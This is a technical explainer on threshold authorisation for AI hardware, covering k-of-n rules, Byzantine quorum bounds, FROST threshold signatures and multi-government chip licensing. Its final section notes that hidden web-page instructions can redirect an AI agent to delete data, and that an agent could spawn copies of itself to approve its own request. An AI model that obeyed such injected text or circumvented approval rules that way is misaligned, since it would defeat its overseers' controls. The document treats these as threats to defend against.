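Under a ten-of-twelve rule, the server starts almost every time, but the count doesn't show whether a refused accelerator has a temporary fault or altered firmware. A k-of-n rule allows up to n − k unauthorised components, so the owner should choose k assuming that an attacker will reach that limit. If two components have been altered, the other ten must all pass for the server to start, which they do 90.4% of the time.

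The owner can often reduce false refusals without lowering k. Suppose each refused component gets one retry and the faults are temporary and independent. The chance of two false refusals in a row is 1 in 10,000, so all twelve components pass 99.88% of the time. This pass rate is higher than that of an eleven-of-twelve rule without retries, and the retry admits no unauthorised component. Altered firmware produces the same wrong measurement on every attempt, so retrying doesn't help an attacker. Retries don't fix lasting faults, such as a broken chip, so these are a better reason to set k below n.

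If k is below n, the system has to isolate the components it refuses. They must not receive the workload's data, read another component's memory or send anything that the others will use. Giving them no work is not enough, because they are still powered and connected.

NVIDIA's products include several ways to separate GPUs. NVIDIA (2019), in a guide to its Fabric Manager software that it has since updated, explains how an administrator can make the driver ignore a GPU, which hides it from applications. This is meant for faulty GPUs, and a hostile GPU hidden this way might still be able to reach other parts of the system. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* describes partitions, which are groups of GPUs with separate data paths over NVLink. A GPU can belong to only one partition at a time, so a refused GPU could be placed alone in one. The approved GPUs can also run in confidential mode.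 According to ACM Queue, a Hopper GPU in this mode has a firewall that blocks other GPUs on NVLink from its protected memory.

The allowance n − k should therefore be no larger than the number of hostile components the owner can isolate, and k should be no smaller than the number of components the job needs.

### Why a switch may have to be mandatory

A rule that only counts approvals treats an accelerator and a switch as interchangeable. A refused accelerator can sit idle, but the accelerators send data to one another through the switches, and in NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode they send this data unencrypted. Each accelerator in the example server has 18 NVLink connections, with four to each of two switches and five to each of the other two. If traffic is spread evenly, one compromised switch could copy 22% to 28% of it. The switch might also ignore the partitions and pass data to a refused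 accelerator.

The owner of an H100 server can't leave the switch out. NVIDIA warns that if a switch is unavailable, the GPUs fail to join the NVLink network and applications don't launch. Servers with the previous generation of GPU, the A100, had six switches for every eight GPUs, and an administrator could disable a failed switch and run with five sixths of the bandwidth. If a ten-of-twelve rule accepted the example server with a refused switch, the owner would have to either keep using the switch and risk leaking data, or disable it and have a server that doesn't work.

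On eight-GPU Blackwell servers, NVIDIA's NVLink encryption removes the risk of a leak, but the GPUs still need the switch to communicate.

### How many verifiers should approve

A verifier threshold is calculated differently because it concerns the parties that judge the components. Suppose n verifiers examine accelerator 5, and an attacker controls up to f of them. The attacker can make those verifiers approve an altered accelerator or reject a sound one.

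To prevent a false approval, the compromised verifiers must not be able to reach the threshold by themselves:

k ≥ f + 1

To prevent a blockade, the honest verifiers must be able to reach it without them:

k ≤ n − f

Both conditions can hold only if f + 1 ≤ n − f, which means n ≥ 2f + 1. With two compromised verifiers, the owner needs at least five verifiers in total. If there are exactly five, k must be 3, so three-of-five is the only rule that works.

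| Rule | Compromised verifiers needed for a false approval | Compromised verifiers needed for a blockade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row add up to n + 1, so raising k strengthens one protection only by weakening the other. An owner who fears a leak more than an outage might choose four-of-five. Improving both protections requires adding verifiers.

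The value of f is an assumption about the attacker, and the binomial formula can help test it. If each verifier has an independent 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least three of five are compromised is about 0.12%. That is roughly one-fortieth of the risk with a single verifier, though the advantage shrinks if the verifiers share a weakness.

Honest verifiers can also make mistakes. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, include this in rules for committees of AI agents, but the arithmetic applies to any verifier. Let e be the number of honest verifiers that might wrongly approve a bad component, and u the number that might fail to approve a good one, whether through error or silence. The conditions become:

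f + e + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − f − u

A three-of-five rule could withstand one compromised verifier and one honest verifier that makes a mistake. To protect against two compromised verifiers and one mistaken approval or rejection, k must be at least 4 and at most n − 3, which requires at least seven verifiers.

A verifier threshold can also make false refusals rarer without weakening the component threshold. Suppose each of five honest verifiers has an independent 1% chance of refusing a sound component. Under a three-of-five rule, the component fails only if at least three refuse it, which happens about once in 100,000 checks. All twelve components would then pass 99.99% of the time. This works only for the verifiers' own errors, since all five will refuse the accelerator if it has a broken connection.

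### When two decisions could conflict

With n = 2f + 1, the verifiers can safely answer a yes-or-no question such as whether accelerator 5 may run. But decisions that exclude one another may need more verifiers.

Suppose an owner has two servers, East and West, but is allowed to run only one of them. Five verifiers, A to E, use a three-of-five rule, and an attacker controls D and E. A receives the request for East first and approves it, while B receives the request for West first and approves that. D and E sign both. East then has valid signatures from A, D and E, and West has valid signatures from B, D and E, so both meet the threshold even though every honest verifier followed the rules.

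Cryptocurrencies face the same problem when someone tries to spend the same money twice. *Secret Quorums* (2024) describes the usual solution, which is to make any two approving groups, or quorums, share at least one honest member. That member won't approve both payments, so at most one can go through.

The necessary overlap follows from counting. Two groups of k verifiers have 2k places between them, but there are only n verifiers to fill the places. At least 2k − n verifiers must therefore belong to both groups. Up to f of these may be compromised, so the overlap must be larger than f:

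2k − n ≥ f + 1

The honest verifiers must still be able to approve something without the compromised ones, so k can be at most n − f. Putting this largest value of k into the inequality gives:

2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, and therefore n ≥ 3f + 1

For f = 2, the owner needs seven verifiers, and k must be exactly 5. Any two groups of five share at least three members, and at least one of these is honest.

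*Odontoceti* (2025) reaches the same result by contradiction. Suppose two groups of five approved conflicting requests. Each would contain at least three honest verifiers, and no honest verifier could be in both. That makes at least six honest verifiers and two compromised ones, or at least eight in total, but there are only seven.

This stricter rule is useful when the verifiers divide a limited resource, such as a fixed allowance of computation for several owners, or choose between alternatives, such as which version of a revocation list is the latest. An owner with five verifiers could still make such decisions with a four-of-five rule, but could tolerate only one compromised verifier.

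### What the larger bound assumes

The bound of 3f + 1 applies when there is no trusted tally, messages may arrive late, and verifiers sign their votes. Changing any of these assumptions can change the number of verifiers needed.

A trusted tally is a single service that collects the votes and records each permit. Once it has issued the permit for East, it rejects the one for West, however many approvals West has. Five verifiers are then enough for f = 2. But the tally becomes a central controller for this part of the decision, and an attacker who took it over could issue both permits.

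Timing matters because a silent verifier might be compromised or merely slow. University notes entitled *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerence (Castro and Liskov)* explain how this affects the number of verifiers needed, n. A system that must keep working when f verifiers are silent can wait for only n − f replies. The silent verifiers might all be honest, so f of the replies could still come from compromised ones. The n − 2f honest replies must outnumber these, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

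*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, by Castro and Liskov, describes a well-known method for tolerating Byzantine faults, in which a party may behave in any way at all, including lying. Earlier methods either relied on messages arriving within a known time or were too slow for practical use.

If messages reliably arrive within a time limit, 2f + 1 verifiers can be enough even without a tally. A and B could forward the signed votes to each other and wait before either permit took effect. They would see that D and E had signed for both servers, and could then cancel the permits. An attacker who delayed the messages beyond the limit would defeat this protection.

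Without signatures, the owner may need more than 3f + 1 verifiers. Suppose someone asks the verifiers for the latest revocation list. If each list has a signature that the verifiers can't forge, one honest verifier in the overlap is enough to supply the latest list. Without such signatures, the honest verifiers in the overlap must outnumber the compromised ones. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) therefore requires an overlap of 2f + 1 instead of f + 1, which by the same steps as before gives n ≥ 4f + 1, or nine verifiers for f = 2.

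Special hardware can reduce the number of verifiers needed again. If each verifier had a secure counter that gave every signed vote a new number, a compromised verifier couldn't sign two different votes with the same number, so it couldn't support both East and West as the same decision. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) proves that a system can't work with fewer than 3f + 1 parties unless at least 2f + 1 of them have a component that prevents such conflicting votes. For f = 2, five verifiers would be enough if all five had one. The physical attacks that Sakurai describes show that the assumption of secure hardware can fail.

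| Conditions | Verifiers needed | With f = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted tally | 2f + 1 | 3 of 5 |
| No tally, signed votes, possible delays | 3f + 1 | 5 of 7 |
| As above, with a secure counter in every verifier | 2f + 1 | 3 of 5 |
| No tally, unsigned records, possible delays | 4f + 1 | 7 of 9 |

### Weights, mandatory members and quotas

Some members matter more than others, so a rule can give each one a weight, w, and require a minimum total, T:

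w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ T

A rule can also make some members mandatory, or set a separate quota for each group. For the example server, it might require all four switches and at least six of the eight accelerators to pass. Like a ten-of-twelve rule, this allows two refusals, but only among the accelerators.

Weights can produce the same rule. For example, each switch could have three votes and each accelerator one, for a total of 20, with 18 required. The server can lose two accelerators and still have 18 votes, but losing one switch leaves it with 17. A component is mandatory if its weight is larger than the number of votes the system can lose and still meet the threshold.

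The disadvantage is that false refusals of switches now matter more. At a false refusal rate of 1%, all four switches pass only 96.1% of the time, and adding the accelerator quota hardly changes this figure. One retry for each switch would raise the server's chance of starting to 99.95%, again assuming the faults are temporary and independent.

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proposes examining such rules by listing the smallest groups that can cause an action. The rule for the example server has 28 such groups, and each includes all four switches. A plain ten-of-twelve rule has 66, of which 38 lack at least one switch.

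The same exercise can show that a verifier's power doesn't match its number of votes. Suppose three verifiers have five votes, five votes and one vote, and approval requires six. Any two of them can approve, so the rule is equivalent to two-of-three, and the verifier with one vote has as much power as the others.

A mandatory verifier can guarantee that all approving groups overlap. *Mathematical Analysis and Algorithms for Federated Byzantine Agreement Systems* (2019) gives an example in which one member belongs to every approving group, and some pairs of groups have no other member in common. The groups can make conflicting decisions if that member is compromised, and can't make any decisions if it goes offline. More complicated quotas are hard to check by eye. Another example in the paper has 37,888 possible approving groups, any two of which share at least four members.

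Quotas are especially useful when one organisation runs several verifiers. Suppose one organisation runs three verifiers and three others run two each, making nine in total. An attacker might take over any one organisation, so f could be as high as 3. A simple count would then require ten verifiers to prevent conflicting decisions.

*Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* (2026) sets out more general conditions developed by the computer scientists Malkhi and Reiter. They start from a list of the sets of members that might be compromised together. For each set, any two approving groups must share at least one member outside it, and at least one approving group must have no members in it.

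A rule that requires all the verifiers from any three of the four organisations meets both conditions. Any two approving groups share at least two organisations, and the attacker controls only one. If the compromised organisation refuses to vote, the other three can still approve. Nine verifiers are therefore enough, although each honest organisation now needs all its verifiers to be working.

### Why n must stay fixed

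Counting only the members that respond would let an attacker lower the threshold by silencing members, although it would prevent a broken connection from causing a refusal.

Suppose five verifiers decide by a majority of those that reply, and an attacker controls two of them. If all five reply, the attacker is one vote short. But if the attacker cuts off two of the three honest verifiers, only three verifiers reply, and the attacker's two are a majority. If n were fixed at five, approval would still require three votes, and the attacker would have only two.

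Component thresholds have the same weakness. A ten-of-twelve rule requires about 83% of the components to pass. If the owner applied that percentage only to components that respond, an attacker with four altered accelerators could make them ignore the check. The other eight would give a 100% pass rate, and the server would start with the altered accelerators still in it. If n is fixed at twelve, only eight of the twelve pass, and the server doesn't start.

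A system with a fixed n can still report silent devices separately, and some of the protocols that Ahmadi and colleagues reviewed do so. These reports help an engineer find a broken cable, but a silent device must not count as a pass.

A fixed n makes it easier to cause an outage. Anyone who can silence three components can stop a server that uses a ten-of-twelve rule. The owner accepts this risk in return for protection against a false approval.

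### Changing the members

Components break and verifiers are taken out of service, so even a fixed n sometimes has to change. An attacker could use the procedure for changing the list of verifiers to get around the rule.

Suppose the owner removes one broken accelerator from the example server and changes the rule from ten-of-twelve to nine-of-eleven. The rule still allows two refusals, but k has fallen by one. If four more removals each lowered k in the same way, the rule would be five-of-seven. The owner should therefore set a minimum value for k that removals cannot change, and record each removal as a new decision with its own authorisation.

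Changing the list of members should be at least as hard as getting an approval. Wu and colleagues found a gap of this sort in a model of a protocol from their own company. The ordinary route to an action needs five separately controlled parties, but a route that replaces a certificate needs only three.

In NVIDIA's procedure for removing a faulty GPU, for example, the administrator adds the GPU's unique ID to a list of excluded devices, updates the expected number of GPUs in the health-check script, and restarts the system. The GPU stays excluded even if someone moves it to another slot. A replacement GPU, however, becomes available without any change to the list. This is convenient for repairs, but an authorisation system should exclude every new component until someone approves it.

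Changing verifiers can also lead to conflicting decisions. Suppose the owner changes the list from A, B, C, D and E to C, D, E, F and G. If some servers still use the old list, A, B and C could approve one request while D, F and G approve a conflicting one, because no verifier is in both groups. To prevent this, each list needs a version number that every approval includes, and the old list must stop being valid before the new one takes effect. This also prevents someone who stole the keys of retired verifiers from continuing to use them.

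He and Yu would treat a software update to a verifier as a similar change, because the verifier might now make different mistakes and the old estimates of e and u might be wrong. They suggest raising the threshold to n − f or referring decisions to a human until someone has tested the group again. With seven verifiers and f = 1, a five-of-seven rule would become six-of-seven.

### When the count falls below k during operation

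A system that starts with enough approvals can lose them later if a check finds altered firmware, an approval expires, or a component stops responding. Repeated checks also give more chances for false refusal. If the example server checked all its components once an hour, and each component had a 1% chance of being falsely refused at each check, a twelve-of-twelve rule would wrongly refuse the server about every nine hours. An eleven-of-twelve rule would do so about once a week, and a ten-of-twelve rule about once every 200 days.

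The owner has to decide in advance what should happen then. Stopping at once protects secret data best but may destroy hours of work. Letting the current job finish avoids this loss but gives an attacker more time. As a compromise, the system can save its progress before stopping, or continue with fewer components.

NVIDIA's software has similar policies for hardware faults, though not for failed authorisation. When Fabric Manager starts on a server without virtual machines, it ignores GPUs that have failed and connects the rest. NVIDIA warns that this policy doesn't apply to faults that occur later, while a job is running. On A100 servers, an administrator can decide whether running jobs should continue or stop if Fabric Manager itself shuts down. On H100 servers, running jobs continue, but new jobs fail to launch unless the administrator has turned on a setting called persistence mode.

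For larger systems, NVIDIA's *NMX Manager (NMX-M) Documentation* describes a "degraded" state, in which some GPUs are out of use and the rest communicate at full speed. NVIDIA considers a partition in this state operational. But according to version 85.1.1100 of the documentation (2025), losing a switch can make a partition "unhealthy", meaning it is no longer operational. The example server's rule makes the same distinction between accelerators and switches.

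A server running at reduced capacity may lose more than the refused component. When several customers share an H100 server, NVIDIA divides it by default into partitions of eight, four, two or one GPU. If GPU 5 fails, the other seven can't form a single default partition. The largest they can form contains GPUs 1 to 4. GPUs 6 and 8 can form a pair, and GPU 7 has to run alone.

A reduced mode also needs its own rule. If the server simply switched from six accelerators to four whenever too few passed, an attacker could silence a few of them to get the weaker rule. The reduced mode should therefore permit less. For the example server, the policy might be:

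| Components that pass | What the server may do |
|---|---|
| Four switches and at least six accelerators | Run the full workload on the approved accelerators |
| Four switches and four or five accelerators | Save its progress, erase secret data and run only public workloads |
| Fewer than four switches or fewer than four accelerators | Erase its keys and stop |

Isolating a component after it fails doesn't remove the keys and data it already has. In the flexHEG protocol, for example, each sender shares one session key with all its receivers. If accelerator 7 fails a check during a job, every accelerator that has sent it data must create a new session key and share it only with the remaining receivers. Accelerator 7 may still have copies of earlier data, and the results it contributed may be wrong, so it is safest to restart the job from a copy saved before accelerator 7's last successful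 check.

Outages can also leave too few verifiers to meet the threshold. If three of five go offline, the other two can't issue new approvals, but existing approvals remain valid until they expire. With approvals that last 24 hours and renewals due after 12, engineers would have at least 12 hours to restore a verifier before any component had to stop. The drawback is that an accelerator whose firmware is altered just after its approval could keep running for up to a day, unless the verifiers can cancel the approval early.

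## Who issues authorisations, and can that power be divided?

Peer-to-peer verification can leave the power to authorise components with a single key-holder. Suppose all twelve components of the example server check one another, and each also needs a licence. If every component accepts licences signed with the same key, whoever holds that key can stop the whole server by refusing to sign. The key-holder can also license the stolen accelerator 5, and its peers will accept it because its firmware is unaltered and its licence is valid.

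A vote can have the same weakness. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) models a system in which the people affected by an AI agent decide how much computation it may use. Supporters and opponents contribute credits. For each side, the rule adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total, so many small contributors can outweigh one large one. Five supporters giving 4 credits each would score (5 × 2)² = 100, and one opponent giving 36 would score 36, so the agent could run if it also met an outside safety standard.

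The result of the vote becomes a signed licence, which the chips enforce. But the holder of the signing key could ignore the vote and sign any licence. Chandra and colleagues therefore treat the key-holder as the real governing authority, and suggest the key could belong to a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives who must act together.

### Several signatures or one shared signature

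A group can share the power to sign in two ways. Suppose three regulators, A, B and C, must license accelerator 5 under a two-of-three rule.

With separate signatures, each regulator has its own private key. The accelerator stores all three public keys and counts the valid signatures on a licence. It must check that the signatures cover the same licence and come from different keys, or regulator A could sign twice and be counted twice.

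With a threshold signature, the regulators hold shares of a single private key, and any two of them can produce a signature together. The accelerator stores one public key and checks one signature, as if a single regulator had signed.

Separate signatures need more data and more checking than a single threshold signature. In Petrie's embedded off-switch, each of up to 10,000 security blocks on a chip needs its own licence. At 64 bytes per signature, a common size, each renewal needs up to 640 kilobytes of signatures per chip with one signature per licence, and up to 1.28 megabytes with two. Each block would also have to store three public keys, though it could check both signatures with the same circuit. A threshold signature would save the regulators little work, because two of them must take part either way.

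### Splitting a key into shares

The standard way to split a key comes from Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979). For a two-of-three rule, the method uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret key is 7. A dealer picks a random slope, such as 3, and gets the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. Each regulator gets the height at a different point:

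- A gets f(1) = 10
- B gets f(2) = 13
- C gets f(3) = 16

A and B can see that the line rises by 3 with each step, so going back one step from A's point gives 10 − 3 = 7. The other two pairs get the same answer. A alone knows only one point, and a line through it could have any height at zero. Real schemes use remainders after division by a very large prime number, so that every possible secret is equally likely to someone with only one share. If the rule requires three shares, the dealer uses a parabola instead of a line, and higher thresholds use more complicated curves.

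The secret is also a weighted sum of the shares. For A and B, the weights are 2 and −1:

2 × 10 − 1 × 13 = 7

The weights depend only on who takes part. A and C, for example, would use 1.5 and −0.5.

Shamir's method protects a key in storage, but not while the regulators use it. To sign a licence, they would have to combine two shares on one computer, which would then have the whole key. Its operator could keep a copy and sign alone from then on.

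### Signing without assembling the key

FROST is a method for signing with the shares while they stay apart. The Internet Research Task Force, a sister organisation of the IETF, published it as RFC 9591 in 2024. FROST produces Schnorr signatures, a type in which the private key s appears in a simple sum:

z = r + c × s

Here r is a random number the signer uses only once. The signer publishes a commitment to r, which fixes r without revealing it. The number c is a hash of the commitment, the public key and the message. The signature consists of the commitment and z.

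Because s is a weighted sum of the shares, each regulator can calculate part of z:

1. A and B each choose random numbers and send commitments to a coordinator.
2. The coordinator sends both of them the licence and the full set of commitments.
3. A and B decide whether to approve the licence. If they do, each calculates c.
4. Each uses its own random numbers and share to calculate its part of z, and sends that part to the coordinator.
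5. The coordinator adds the parts together to complete the signature.

Suppose A's random number is 4, B's is 9, and c is 5. Leaving out the division by a prime, the calculation is:

A's part: 4 + 5 × 2 × 10 = 104

B's part: 9 − 5 × 1 × 13 = −56

Total: 104 − 56 = 48

A single signer with the whole key, 7, and the random number 13 would have got the same result, since 13 + 5 × 7 = 48, but here nobody had to assemble the key. In the real protocol, each signer uses two random numbers and combines them in a way that depends on the licence and everyone's commitments. This prevents an attacker from forging a licence by mixing parts from different signing sessions.

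RFC 9591 specifies how to sign but mostly leaves key creation to other protocols. An appendix describes a trusted dealer who creates the key and hands out the shares. The dealer briefly knows the whole key and could keep it, which would defeat the purpose of splitting it. The regulators can avoid this with distributed key generation, in which they create the shares together and nobody ever has the whole key.

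FROST also wouldn't work with Petrie's main design as it stands, because it produces Schnorr signatures and his security blocks check ECDSA signatures. The blocks could have a circuit for Schnorr signatures instead, or the regulators could use one of the more complicated protocols for threshold ECDSA.

### Who signed, and how to replace a signer

| | Separate signatures | FROST |
|---|---|---|
| What the component stores | Every signer's public key, and the threshold | One public key |
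| What the licence reveals | Which keys signed it | Neither the signers nor the threshold |
| How the signers work | Each signs alone, in any order | The same group must complete both rounds |
| How to replace a signer | Give every component a new list of keys | Give the signers new shares and keep the public key |

If someone finds a licence for the stolen accelerator 5, separate signatures show which two regulators to investigate. A FROST signature would look the same whichever two regulators produced it. The coordinator's records would show who took part, but A and B might run the coordinator themselves and delete them. Wu and colleagues recommend asking who can suppress the records of an action, as well as who can carry it out. However, governments that fear retaliation might prefer a signature that hides who approved a licence.

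With either method, A and B could issue a licence without telling C. Petrie and colleagues note that it's harder to prove that nobody has issued a licence than to prove that one exists, which only requires producing it. C knows that A and B must both have helped issue any valid licence that C didn't sign, but C can't be sure of seeing every licence.

Replacing a signer is easy with separate signatures if the components can update their lists of public keys. Once accelerator 5 removes C's public key, it no longer accepts C's signature, even if C keeps the private key. But whoever controls the updates can choose the signers. Petrie's off-switch prevents such changes by building the public keys into the chip's wiring, so nobody can replace a signer on chips already sold.

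With a threshold signature, the signers can change while the public key in the wiring stays the same. The current holders run a protocol that replaces their shares with points on a new line that has the same height at zero. If the new slope is 5, the new shares are 12, 17 and 22, and the third can go to a new regulator, D. C's old share doesn't work with a new one, because combining C's 16 with B's new 17 gives 3 × 17 − 2 × 16 = 19, which is not the key.

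Two old shares still work together, though. If A kept its old share of 10, A and C could combine it with C's 16 and get 7. The chip couldn't detect this because the public key hasn't changed. If C might keep its share, A and B must both delete their old ones.

### Licences from several governments

Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEG chips could require licences signed by governments. A licence might need a signature from any one government in a set, from a majority, or from all of them. It could cover general use of the chip or a single training run. Changing the rules the chips enforce could also require signatures from certain key states or a large majority of participants.

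*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a later part of the same series, extends this idea to mutual vetoes. In the simplest version, each bloc of states could disable much of the other blocs' AI hardware by withholding licences. A narrower version would apply only to training runs that push the frontier or to large new deployments of existing models, but it would be harder to implement because it would require a way to recognise which workloads count.

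States are expected to use the veto rarely. Its main purpose would be to give states that are falling behind some leverage to press the leaders to slow down or share their technology.

These are all proposals. In April 2026, Ansari rated multiparty control of training runs "speculative", the lowest of four grades, and found no prototype. That rating applies to the whole arrangement rather than to threshold signatures, which are much more mature. Embedded off-switches are rated one grade higher. Ansari's open questions include who would manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, what to do if one doesn't respond, and how much delay approvals would add before training starts.

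Ansari expects many states to reject any system that gives one party the power to disable their chips remotely. A system that required several jurisdictions to agree might be more acceptable, but nobody has designed one in detail.

### Vetoes and silence

If any one government can license a chip, no government can block the others, but each can approve its own chips without limit. If all governments must sign, any one of them can block everyone's chips. A majority rule avoids both problems but lets the majority deny licences to the minority. With three blocs and a two-of-three rule, for example, two blocs could license each other's chips and refuse licences to the third.

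If a government doesn't respond, the chip gets no signature from it, just as if it had refused. The rule could treat silence as consent after a deadline, but an attacker could then get approval by cutting off the signers' communications.

Another option is to require fewer signatures to extend a licence than to issue a new one. For example, a new licence might need two of three signatures, while any one government could extend an existing licence for 30 days on the same terms. A deadlock would then not stop every chip at once. But one friendly government could keep a rule-breaker's chips running, so the rules would have to limit the number of extensions.

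Petrie and colleagues would limit the power of the licence issuers with a "baseline ruleset", which permits some work even without a licence. It might allow any computation on a small cluster, or the use of a particular AI model with approved safeguards. They compare this to a bill of rights. However, nobody could reliably force owners to update the baseline, so mistakes in it might be permanent. For example, a model that seemed safe when approved might turn out to be dangerous.

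States could also do without a shared issuer. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments that other parties can verify, in which an owner subjects its own chips to a rule for a fixed period and can't withdraw early. Two rival states could make matching commitments and renew them well before they expire, so that a missed renewal would serve as a warning. They could take turns committing a few chips at a time, so that neither had to commit all its chips first. Neither state could shut down the other's chips, but either could leave once its own commitment expired.

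### Stolen and lost keys

A rule that reduces the danger of stolen keys increases the danger of lost ones. Suppose each of three key-holders has a 1% chance per year of having its key stolen and a 1% chance of losing it, and all these events are independent.

| Rule | Chance that a thief gets enough keys | Chance that too few keys remain to sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
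| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| 3 of 3, with one backup of each key | 0.0008% | 0.03% |

The last row assumes that each copy has the same 1% risks as the original. Backups make theft easier, since a thief can take either copy, but they make loss much rarer. They therefore remove much of the risk of requiring every signature, though any signer can still veto by refusing to sign.

Losing a signing key is especially serious with Petrie's hardwired public keys. If the regulators can no longer sign, every chip that uses the matching public key will stop permanently when its allowance runs out. He recommends several encrypted backups in different places, strict physical access controls, and hardware security modules, which are devices that store a key and sign with it without releasing it.

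The figures in the table depend on the key-holders being independent. If they all keep their backups with the same company, one burglary or fire could affect every key.

### The same rule with and without separation

Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, offer a test of whether signers are really separate. They group everything under common control into a "trust domain". Two machines belong to the same domain if, for example, the same party administers them, updates their software or owns their keys, even if the machines are in different buildings or companies. Several approvals from one domain count as one.

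One of their examples is a payment that needs approval from two of three people. In the first version, the same party controls account recovery for all three. That party can reset two accounts and give both approvals, so the rule provides no separation. The second version keeps the same two-of-three rule, but each person controls their own account, and a separate party must release the payment. The smallest group that can make the payment is then two approvers and the party that releases it.

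Software updates can have the same effect as account recovery. In another example, a device normally signs a message only if one party sends a command and another accepts it. But a third party, which maintains the device, can install new firmware and then sign messages without the other two.

Hardware security modules don't solve this problem by themselves. Wu and colleagues describe a module that signs whenever its client presents the right credentials and approvals. If the client controls all of these, the module can keep the key secret but adds no independent judgement. The module adds that judgement only if its operator controls one of the conditions for signing.

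Their analysis of their own company's protocol shows how this can happen in practice. The protocol normally requires signatures from a user and an online service. But the host computer can replace the certificates that a device uses to check these signatures with certificates for keys the host controls. The device still checks for two signatures, but the host can now make both, which cuts the number of parties needed from five to three. The host can't complete the action alone, because that device and the one that carries out the action must still work. This result comes from source code and design documents, not from an attack on a product.

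### What a shared weakness does to the odds

Shared recovery creates a risk of common-cause failure, in which one fault or compromise affects several supposedly independent parties. This risk can matter more than the threshold.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each of three signers in a given year. If these events are independent, the chance that the attacker gets at least two is

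3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

Now suppose the signers use the same recovery system, which the attacker has a 0.1% chance of compromising. Anyone who controls it can take over all three signers. The attacker fails only if the recovery system and at least two signers remain secure, so the total risk is

1 − (1 − 0.0003) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.13%

The recovery system is a tenth as likely to be compromised as a signer, but adding it makes the total risk more than four times as high. The two-of-three rule is still safer than a single signer, whose risk is 1%, but it loses most of its advantage.

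| Arrangement | Chance that an attacker can sign |
|---|---|
| 2 of 3, with shared recovery | 0.130% |
| 2 of 3, with shared recovery and half the risk for each signer | 0.107% |
| 3 of 5, with shared recovery | 0.101% |
| 3 of 3, with shared recovery | 0.100% |
| 2 of 3, with a separate recovery system for each signer | 0.036% |

Better signers, more signers and a higher threshold can't bring the risk below 0.1%, because an attacker can still go through the recovery system the signers share. Giving each signer its own recovery system reduces the risk much more, even if each one is as likely to be compromised as the shared system.

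Shared software can also cause such a failure. In the FROST example, suppose both regulators use a faulty program that picks predictable random numbers. An attacker who sees the finished signature knows that z is 48 and c is 5. If the attacker can also predict that the random numbers add up to 13, the whole key follows:

(48 − 13) ÷ 5 = 7

If a signer's random numbers were predictable, one licence would be enough to reveal its secret share. RFC 9591 guards against this by mixing the share into the random numbers, but a faulty program might leave out that step. If the regulators used programs from different suppliers, a mistake in one would be less likely to expose the whole key.

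### Counting the independent parties

To find out how many independent parties a rule really requires, the owner can trace each approval to the people and companies behind it:

1. List the approvals, and whatever acts on them, such as the firmware that checks the licence.
2. For each one, write down who administers it, who supplies its software, who holds the key that signs its updates, and who can recover its accounts or keys.
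3. For each name on the list, count the approvals that this party could produce without anyone else's help.
4. Find the smallest group of parties that could produce enough approvals and make them take effect.
5. Find the smallest group that could block an approval.

Suppose the trace for the three regulators gives this result:

| | Regulator A | Regulator B | Regulator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Own staff | Own staff | Firm X |
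| Software supplier | Firm S | Firm S | Own staff |
| Holder of the update key | Firm S | Firm S | Own staff |
| Recovery route | Own vault | Firm X | Own vault |

Firm S could send altered software to A and B and get two approvals. Firm X could also get two, by signing as C's administrator and recovering B's key. Either firm can therefore satisfy the two-of-three rule alone, although neither is a regulator. Firm S could also block every licence with an update that stops A and B from signing.

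If B moved its recovery to its own vault, Firm X could produce only C's approval. B could also take over its update key and inspect Firm S's software before installing it. Firm S could then directly control only A, and any two approvals would need at least two parties.

B's inspectors might still miss a flaw that Firm S had hidden in the software. Wu and colleagues suggest modelling disputed cases both ways. Here, the count is two if the inspection works and one if it doesn't, so a cautious owner would plan for one. The trace also can't show whether parties that are separate today might secretly cooperate.

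The owner should then trace the firmware that checks the licence, using the same method. In some designs, such as Petrie's earlier licensing proposal, the manufacturer can replace that firmware without a regulator's signature.

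## How is authorisation checked among AI agents?

Software agents also need authorisation, which takes more than checking their software. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to maintain its computer systems. The agent notices that a disk is nearly full and asks to delete a table called "old appointments" from the production database, which staff and patients are using. Attestation can show that the agent runs the approved model and code on a sound machine, but not whether anyone still needs the table.

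### What changes when the component is an agent

An AI agent may respond differently to the same request, whereas approved firmware does much the same thing every time. Text that the agent reads can also redirect it, such as hidden instructions on a web page to delete data. Permission therefore usually covers the action as well as the agent's identity. For example, it might allow a particular agent to delete a particular table at the time of the request.

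Checking each action separately can miss dangerous combinations. An agent allowed to read patient records and send email could email the records to a stranger. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) advises reviewers to look for such pairs of tools, and finds that most deployments can't yet address this risk well.

Agents are also easy to copy. *AgentDID* (2026) notes that agents can create other agents in large numbers, which strains systems that register every identity centrally. If a rule required approval from any three agents, one agent could start three copies of itself to approve its own request. The owner therefore has to fix the list of voters in advance, and also has to decide which copy keeps a permission. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) addresses how to conserve authority when someone replaces an agent, splits it into several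 or restores an earlier version.

### One request through a central policy service

In the simplest arrangement, a policy service sits between the agent and the database. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a working version called the Open Agent Passport. When the agent sends its delete command, the service checks it against a written policy, passes it on or refuses it, and signs a record of the decision. The median decision took 53 milliseconds.

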